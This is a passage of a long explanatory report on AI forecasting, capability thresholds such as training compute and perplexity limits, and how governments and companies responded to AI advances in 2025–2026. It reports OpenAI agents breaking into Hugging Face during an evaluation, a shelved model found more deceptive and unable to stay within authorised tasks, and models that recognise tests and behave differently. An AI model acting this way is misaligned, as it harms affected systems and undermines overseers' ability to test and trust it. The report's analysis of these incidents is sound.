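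Todd had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new. The surveyed researchers may have thought the same. Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting, and the researchers' answers suggest they respond more to striking events than to steady trends. Their forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then another 13 years earlier over the following year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared.

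### Deadlines that passed

Company heads have often been too optimistic about AI, as its pioneers were in the 1950s. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road within about a year. Neither happened. Waymo, Google's sister company, did open a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The technology therefore worked in one mapped city, but making a car that can drive anywhere is much harder.

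AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned tracker, had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a leading AI researcher, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by about 2021.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to write 90 per cent of code by 2025.
- Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
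- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The fifth prediction, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, came true. The tracker's compilers choose "the loudest public predictions", so four misses in five is not a typical error rate. Bold predictions with short deadlines are also settled first. The researchers who expected a great mathematical proof in 2054 made a larger error than any of these four, but their forecast date was still decades away.

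LEAP's panellists have remained far more cautious than company heads. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform the top 10% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming it happens this century. They answered in April and May, before the mathematical results. By November, Croxton was reporting in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) on experts who thought superintelligent AI might arrive in 2027. Croxton's article does not show that the panel's median has moved, because journalists look for people who have changed their minds.

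### Output, jobs and the pace of organisations

AI had produced no large effect on economic output or employment by October 2026, according to Todd, and most forecasters had expected none so soon. Company heads had expected more. Altman wrote in January 2025 that agents might "materially change the output of companies" that year. Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, a forecast that can't be fully judged until 2030. Rapid revenue growth is consistent with the lack of a large economic effect, since $100 billion a year is less than 0.1 per cent of world output.

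Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect such delays to continue. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on its capabilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones.

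Tests of open-ended work support the second point. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two best models then available. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in METR's original study, no model succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half of the tasks, the half most like real work.

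These results describe only the models available at the time, and the weaknesses could shrink as quickly as those in mathematics did. The argument about organisations depends less on any particular model. If that argument is right, AI may be in the early part of a productivity J-curve, when it is too early to tell from the statistics whether gains will follow.

People who expect AI to speed up its own research reply that this use could advance faster than AI use in the rest of the economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario that starts with software equivalent to 100,000 expert AI researchers, and predicts progress fast enough to produce models better than the best human researchers. An AI company has less reorganising to do than a hospital or a ministry, because its staff already understand the technology and can use a new model before anyone else.

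METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far that AI has begun to speed up AI R&D. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to three times), and AI probably accounted for most of the increase. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

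Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the finding rules out the strongest form of an objection he has seen economists make, that a shortage of computing power for experiments would cancel the benefit of extra researchers. The finding does not rule out a shortage later. Suppose people's work takes 60 per cent of the time needed for an advance and waiting for experiments takes the other 40 per cent. If AI makes the work ten times as fast, the advance takes 46 per cent of the original time (6 + 40), and research goes about 2.2 times as fast. If the work took no time, research would still go only 2.5 times as fast. A company in that position would have seen its progress double and would have little more to gain unless AI also reduced the number of experiments it needed.

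Neither side has fully answered the other, because faster research inside a few companies would not by itself show that hospitals or ministries can change more quickly. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that such disputes rest more on beliefs about history than on technical facts. They cite the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal production in the 1900s to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Their argument fits the dispute over the economy better than the one over capability, where evidence has changed some people's minds. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before, though he still considers runaway progress "far from inevitable".

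For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked AI researchers what evidence would change their views. Eight answers were about coding ability, and one researcher wanted to know when models would reach a 40-hour time horizon. Two named a company's decision to keep its best models for its own research, a sign that outsiders might not notice.

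## How AI capability thresholds are defined and tested

An AI capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which an AI system needs new safeguards or a new decision about it. Setting the level beforehand makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away. Air Marshal Dowding similarly said in 1935 what he wanted to see before he would fund radar. Detecting one aircraft was enough to settle his doubt, but no single demonstration shows how capable an AI model is. Lawmakers and companies therefore use substitutes: the computing power that went into a model, its performance on particular dangerous tasks, or a general measure of capability.

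### Training compute in law

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities.

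Compute is attractive as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common approximation is six times the number of adjustable values in the model times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. For 500 billion values and 30 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the Californian threshold.

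Training compute works as a threshold only if more capable models use more of it. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers in several countries were assuming more capable models would come from ever larger pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were already improving results by letting models reason for longer before answering, which uses compute after training has finished and so does not count towards the training total.

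On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave stronger evidence against the 10²⁶ threshold. He disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributed much recent progress to better algorithms. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest models may still have exceeded the threshold. If so, the law may still cover the models that matter most.

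Since June, Anthropic has suggested lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁵. This tenfold reduction would help for a while, but if better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, it would offset only about two years of progress.

### Dangerous abilities in company frameworks

Companies' own thresholds usually concern what a model could help someone do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model's biological and chemical ability as High if it can help a novice with basic technical training create a known threat, and if that help is meaningful compared with what the tools of 2021 offered. A High rating requires safeguards before release. The next level, Critical, includes models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and it requires safeguards during development as well.

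Capability thresholds are closer than counts of computing operations to what leaders fear, but they are harder to test. Testers use written questions and harmless laboratory tasks because they cannot ask novices to build a weapon and count how many succeed. They then have to judge whether the model's help is "meaningful", and they often work for the company that wants to release the model.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

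A general measure places models on one scale without listing their uses in advance, so it suits a general-purpose technology. Two examples are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did over the previous two years.

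In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, with lower values meaning better prediction. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss at that step is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. The average loss over the whole text is also called log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have an average loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

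In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that training better predictors is the main source of progress in AI, and published OpenAI's scores. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted companies to limit how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) could surpass people, and to loosen the limits as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

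The published scores show why leaders might want such a limit soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on code from the company's own systems. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and at a rate of 0.156 a year after that. At the old rate, a company would have taken more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below the best current score, but at the new rate it would take about four months. However, the sample of test data was small, and according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

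Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose a model has a total loss of 70 on a text it splits into 100 tokens, or 0.70 per token. A model that predicts the same text equally well but splits it into 130 tokens would have a loss of only 0.54 per token. OpenAI staff replied that correcting for this would not be hard. One way is to divide the total loss by the number of characters.

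### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing his company's scores in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but gave three objections to using it as a limit.

First, loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese technology report, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model. OpenAI's history supports Kaplan's argument. By Mowshowitz's reading of the published scores, pretraining barely improved in the almost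 three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so loss would have shown little of the progress made in that time.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that acts against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) includes a further point from the same reply, that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

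Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a cap on perplexity would slow AI progress. He found that models anyone can download still improved over time when perplexity was held the same, at 52 per cent of the pace of the best models (95 per cent interval, 35 to 75). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies would work harder on other ways to improve their models.

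Kaplan's first objection rules out perplexity as the only measure, but Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements". Kaplan would track loss along with the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The two companies therefore disagree more about how much loss should count than about what to measure. Measuring AI's effect on research is difficult, as METR found at Anthropic.

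### From a test to a decision

A threshold changes nothing until people have built a test for it, run the model on the test and interpreted the result, and someone with authority has acted on that result.

A capability test can become useless before anyone has finished writing rules based on it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle, but the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. An official who in March had chosen 50 per cent as a distant warning sign would have had at most eight months to prepare.

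Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right and further improvement no longer changes the score. The gap between Astra's two results also shows how much scores depend on the way testers run a model. The same model could appear well short of a threshold with one setup and past it with another.

Outside testers may not get enough time or access to discover everything a model can do. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 forum post, argued that the UK's AI safety institute seemed to have had only shallow access to that model before release. It said it would not be surprising if users with more time and better techniques later found dangerous abilities that such testers had missed. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let some outside groups turn its safety filters down or off.

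Reasoning models have made the problem worse. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) notes that many tasks a model fails with little reasoning become possible when it can use more computing power. A low score may therefore mean only that the testers gave the model too little. They can report how the score rises with computing power, but the model may still improve beyond the highest amount they tried.

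A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better, or perform worse, than it would in ordinary use. Pachocki expects such recognition to become more common as models get better at predicting text. He also expects current methods of checking models' behaviour to become less reliable, including reading the reasoning models write out before answering. If he is right, tests will be least reliable when models are close to important thresholds.

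Outsiders may also be testing weaker models than the ones companies use internally. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest released model on the charts. OpenAI's figures also include an unreleased November model. Companies can use such models for their own research months before outsiders could learn from public tests that anyone had crossed a threshold.

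Even an accurate test result may not persuade the person with authority to act on it. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior American national security leaders and experts, and none was confident that they could predict AI's effects or that they knew the best course of action. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, described decision-makers as torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. Another interviewee said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." The interviews don't establish how common that gap is, but in a similar case, demonstrations did more than written reports to persuade the US Navy about radar.

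### What a delay costs

If ability doubles every d months and leaders take L months to act after a model crosses a threshold, ability grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) in that time. With a delay of 12 months and a doubling time of four months, which is close to recent estimates for METR's time horizon, the factor is 2³, or 8.

| Delay before action | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 12 months |
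|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times | 2 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 10.8 times | 4 times |

A government that needs 12 months to put safeguards in place should set its threshold well below the capability level it fears. If it wants safeguards ready before models can do 16-hour tasks, and the length of tasks they can do doubles every four months, it has to start when they can do two-hour tasks. If companies also use their models internally for four months before release, and the government tests only released models, the delay is 16 months and the threshold has to be one-hour tasks, a sixteenth of the feared level.

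The delay is much longer for military equipment. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old pace, and the last of twelve planned American missile submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment. This hypothetical example shows how a sensible purchase could become obsolete before it was delivered.

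The formula assumes a constant doubling time, but the doubling time has shortened recently and could lengthen. It also treats growth in a measure as growth in ability, although a model that can do tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous. Safeguards may also improve during the delay. A deadline can shorten L, because a leader who has agreed beforehand what to do at a threshold has less to decide when a model crosses it.

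### When a false alarm is worth the cost

A leader also has to decide how much evidence to demand before acting. Let F be the loss from a false alarm, M the loss from a miss and p the probability that the danger is real. The expected loss is (1 − p)F from acting and pM from doing nothing, so acting is worthwhile once p exceeds F/(F + M). If the two errors are equally harmful, this threshold is 50 per cent. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent, so the leader should act when the probability is just above 10 per cent, even though almost nine in ten such alarms would prove false.

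A leader can calculate how much a reassuring test result should lower the estimated risk. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the test detects the ability 60 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to (0.2 × 0.4)/(0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.95), or 9.5 per cent, which is just below the threshold for acting. But if the model sometimes recognises the test, and the true detection rate is only 40 per cent, the chance is 13.6 per cent, and the leader should act despite the reassuring result.

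The calculation assumes that acting prevents all the harm and causes no loss when the danger is real. If acting causes a loss of F whether or not the danger is real, and prevents only half the harm, the probability needed to justify acting rises to F/(0.5M), or about 22 per cent in the same example. The formula also omits the option of paying for a better test first, as RAND's president suggested for packet switching, and the tendency of people to stop listening after repeated false alarms.

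The calculation also leaves out who bears the consequences of each error, a factor that contributed to Briggs's caution over uranium. A company that delays a release because of a false alarm bears the loss itself, but the public would bear much of the harm from a missed danger. The company is therefore likely to require stronger evidence of danger before delaying a release than the public would.

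Leaders' estimates of p are also unreliable. If leaders are as overconfident as the security officials in Friedman's survey, one who does nothing because they put the chance of danger at 8 per cent may face an actual chance well above the threshold for acting.

### Evaluators inside the companies

By late 2026, some outside evaluators could examine models and evidence that the public never saw. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions but can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture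 as evaluators. In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

In its October assessment of AI research at Anthropic, METR could share its main conclusions about risk and reveal that redactions had affected them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is plausible, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points where the evidence was hardest to interpret.

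Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic to be trusted as a check on it. METR itself disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Gyges also objected that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it gave METR. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority.

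Embedded evaluators can learn about a strong internal model sooner and test it more thoroughly. They cannot stop a company from using the model, so their work shortens the delay only if somebody with authority reads their findings and acts.

### What carries over from nuclear history

Many proposals for AI thresholds borrow from nuclear regulation. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to make recommendations for AI. She concluded that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, warnings about what failed, and precedents for ambitious ideas. Because she included only works that made such recommendations, her sample favours people who found the comparison helpful.

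Affirmative safety is probably the most transferable practice. In nuclear regulation, an operator has to show that certain risks are below a limit set in advance, and some of the works Hatz reviewed propose the same requirement for AI developers. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, so a test that finds nothing would no longer be enough by itself. Another suggestion is to decide beforehand which events a company must report as incidents.

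In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, according to one of the works in the review, because it believed the plan would preserve American dominance. AI companies and governments will likewise look at who gains from a common limit. The argument over counting tokens, which began on the day OpenAI published its proposal, was a small example of this.

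Inspection transfers less well from nuclear weapons to AI. Inspectors can look for uranium and the large plants that enrich it, and a bomb test can leave radioactive debris in the air. AI models are software, which people can copy, and training one leaves no such trace. Several of the works Hatz reviewed therefore propose monitoring the specialised chips used for AI. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and controlling them does little once someone has released a trained model. Chip controls also weaken if developers can build leading models with less compute, as Anthropic's disclosure suggests. And private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled the early nuclear programmes.

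Nuclear physics also gave leaders a threshold, the critical mass, that scientists could calculate before anyone had built a bomb. Frisch and Peierls got it wrong, but they knew which measurements would correct their figure. AI researchers have no equivalent theory. Pachocki expects transformative abilities to appear when OpenAI's log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he wrote, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

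## What governments and companies did as AI advanced, 2025–2026

Governments and AI companies have had to respond to several sudden advances without an agreed threshold for when to act. Some of these cases are too recent to judge, and much of the evidence about them is still secret.

### DeepSeek surprises Washington

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled the best American ones and had apparently cost far less to train. A week later, American shares lost about $1 trillion in value, and President Trump called R1 "a wake-up call for our industries". In *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, Meyer (2025) thought the administration was as surprised as investors. Days before the shares fell, Trump had announced a privately funded $500 billion plan for data centres.

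Specialists had been following DeepSeek for months. The company had published more than ten papers before January 2025, according to Institutional Investor's *Why DeepSeek's Models Blindsided U.S. Tech Illuminati and Market Whizzes*. In May 2024 it started a price war in China by charging about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated interview with the company's founder, called it "the Chinese AI lab to watch". ArnoldIT's *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* discussed that interview on 31 December 2024, four weeks before the shares fell.

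Brian Chau, who worked on policy in Washington, never heard anyone there mention DeepSeek in 2024. In From the New World's *How DC Missed DeepSeek*, he estimates that common knowledge among researchers takes about two years to reach Washington. This is only his impression, but it fits how officials reacted.

Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, use R1 as their main example. They define a strategic technological surprise as a development that unexpectedly overturns core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and therefore requires a major response. The person surprised has to be someone who makes policy, so R1 qualifies even though it did not shock most AI researchers. A technology can cause such a surprise in six ways:

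- A discovery overturns accepted science, as the discovery of infectious proteins called prions did in 1982.
- A technology arrives earlier than expected.
- People find a use its makers did not intend, such as dropping grenades from hobby drones.
- It spreads faster than rules and habits can adapt.
- It causes harm elsewhere years later, as asbestos did.
- It combines with other inventions, as the internet did with smartphones.

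DeepSeek's R1 fits the second description best. Langan Riekhof and Lin think officials met researchers too rarely, and that China watchers also lacked imagination. These watchers assumed that competitive AI required the most advanced chips, which American export controls kept from China. DeepSeek's engineers got more out of weaker chips by tailoring their software to the hardware, a method programmers had known for decades but largely dropped as chips improved.

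Langan Riekhof and Lin acknowledge that the definition of strategic surprise depends partly on how leaders react. A leader who completely ignored an important development might therefore never suffer a strategic surprise, however much harm followed. They also overstate one past surprise. They write that the Soviet atomic bomb came at least five years before intelligence estimates had predicted, but the most probable date in the CIA memorandum they cite was only about four years too late.

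Officials clearly missed the news about DeepSeek, but it is harder to say what they should have done had they known. *DeepSeek* (Froman, 2025) collects foreign-policy experts' views from the week of the sell-off. One of them, Rush Doshi, described a split between people who thought the company had secretly obtained advanced chips and wanted to keep export controls, and people who thought it had learned to do without those chips and considered the controls a mistake. A well-informed official in 2024 would have faced the same disagreement.

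Investors' alarm over the same event may have been partly mistaken. DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of under $6 million covered only the final training run, and a Hoover Institution paper on the company's researchers mentions a figure closer to half a billion dollars. Share prices recovered some of their losses within the week.

### Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, the company considered it too dangerous for public release and gave it to about 50 organisations so they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar.

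The same day, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called the heads of the biggest American banks to an urgent meeting. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that they wanted to be sure the banks were protecting their systems. Canada's central bank held a similar meeting that Friday. Few leaders in the earlier cases responded to a new technology this fast, although Anthropic had made a quick response easier by talking to American officials before the announcement.

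The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which would normally do the practical work of helping power companies, waterworks and other essential services defend themselves, was in a worse position. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration had cut CISA's funding and staff over the previous year, while its nominee to run the agency awaited Senate confirmation. The government was also fighting Anthropic in court because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

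Anthropic said it had briefed CISA about Mythos Preview. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that two weeks after the launch, CISA still could not use the model, though some other agencies could. CISA got full access in June, but Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reports that the White House had not yet set clear rules for using the model.

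The warning appears to have been justified. The first partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws within weeks, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, and the company then offered the model to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic had an interest in reporting a large number, but the partners had little reason to exaggerate the faults because they were searching their own software. Nobody can count the attacks the repairs prevented. On the evidence so far, Bessent and Powell acted in time, while the rest of the government took two months to equip its own cyber defenders.

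### Eighteen days in June

In June, the administration then issued an executive order setting up a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), published by the legal publication Lawfare, notes that the order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

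On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an Axios report that officials had already tried and failed to persuade the company to pause the release.

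On 26 June, the department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

The public evidence doesn't show why the U.S. government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5. Anthropic thought officials had misunderstood some security flaws in the model, according to Defense Mirror's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* gives two other explanations. Anthropic may have shared a powerful version with a South Korean telephone company without White House permission, or the order may have been part of the wider quarrel between Anthropic and the government.

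The ban has been lifted, but without the government's evidence it remains unclear whether it was a false alarm. In his letter of 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for the trusted partners. The order may have done some good if Anthropic added those safeguards because of it, but it achieved little if they existed all along.

The ban's costs are easier to identify. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that it also shut out cyber defenders from partner countries, who would have used the models to protect their systems. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), a technology industry source expected foreign customers to hesitate over American AI if Washington could switch it off. The administration was promoting AI exports at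 the time.

The legal basis was also weak. A Harvard Law Review essay calls export-control law a "strained fit" for the order. In May 2025, Trump's officials had rescinded a Biden administration rule that would have created a control category for AI models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concluded that the framework had become a licensing system that was "voluntary" in name only.

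### A break-in and a shelved model

In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had thought the agents were isolated from one another, so it had misjudged its own safeguards as well as the model's abilities. The company called the break-in a "warning shot". The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

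According to New York Times reporting summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, the break-in fell into a grey area of European law because the European Union's AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a product's release in Europe. In Washington, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill requiring a way to shut down AI systems, but could not interest enough colleagues.

OpenAI responded faster to its next problem. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

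OpenAI's decision to shelve the model looks like a timely response. The company had the test results, the authority to stop the release and the money to absorb the delay, so it didn't have to persuade a government ministry to act. But it also wrote the standard and ran the tests, and it made the decision while the July break-in was still in the news. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have shelved the model without such recent publicity, or how much harm the model would have caused.

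### Calls for a slower pace

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him.

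Parekh recounts that President Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference, and called Amodei's campaign a hoax. At the United Nations that month, Trump said the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI. Three months earlier, his Commerce Department had taken two models off the market for national security reasons.

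On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the signatories.

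Each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says the controls should stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", as had happened at Hugging Face. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) noted on 6 December that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

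The January deadline falls almost ten months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. If the length of the tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, as METR's earlier chart suggested, it would grow about five and a half times in that period. The delay measures how slowly the government set a requirement, but it is weak evidence of how safe the models were in the meantime, because the companies could adopt good standards well before the deadline.

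### Bills that wait and laws that age

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted a bill to require safety tests, according to Parekh. Five months later it had stalled, along with dozens of others, and the chairman of the House committee in charge did not expect a vote on AI legislation until 2027.

By 4 December members had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in what else they would require:

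- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not add binding federal safety standards for companies to meet.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
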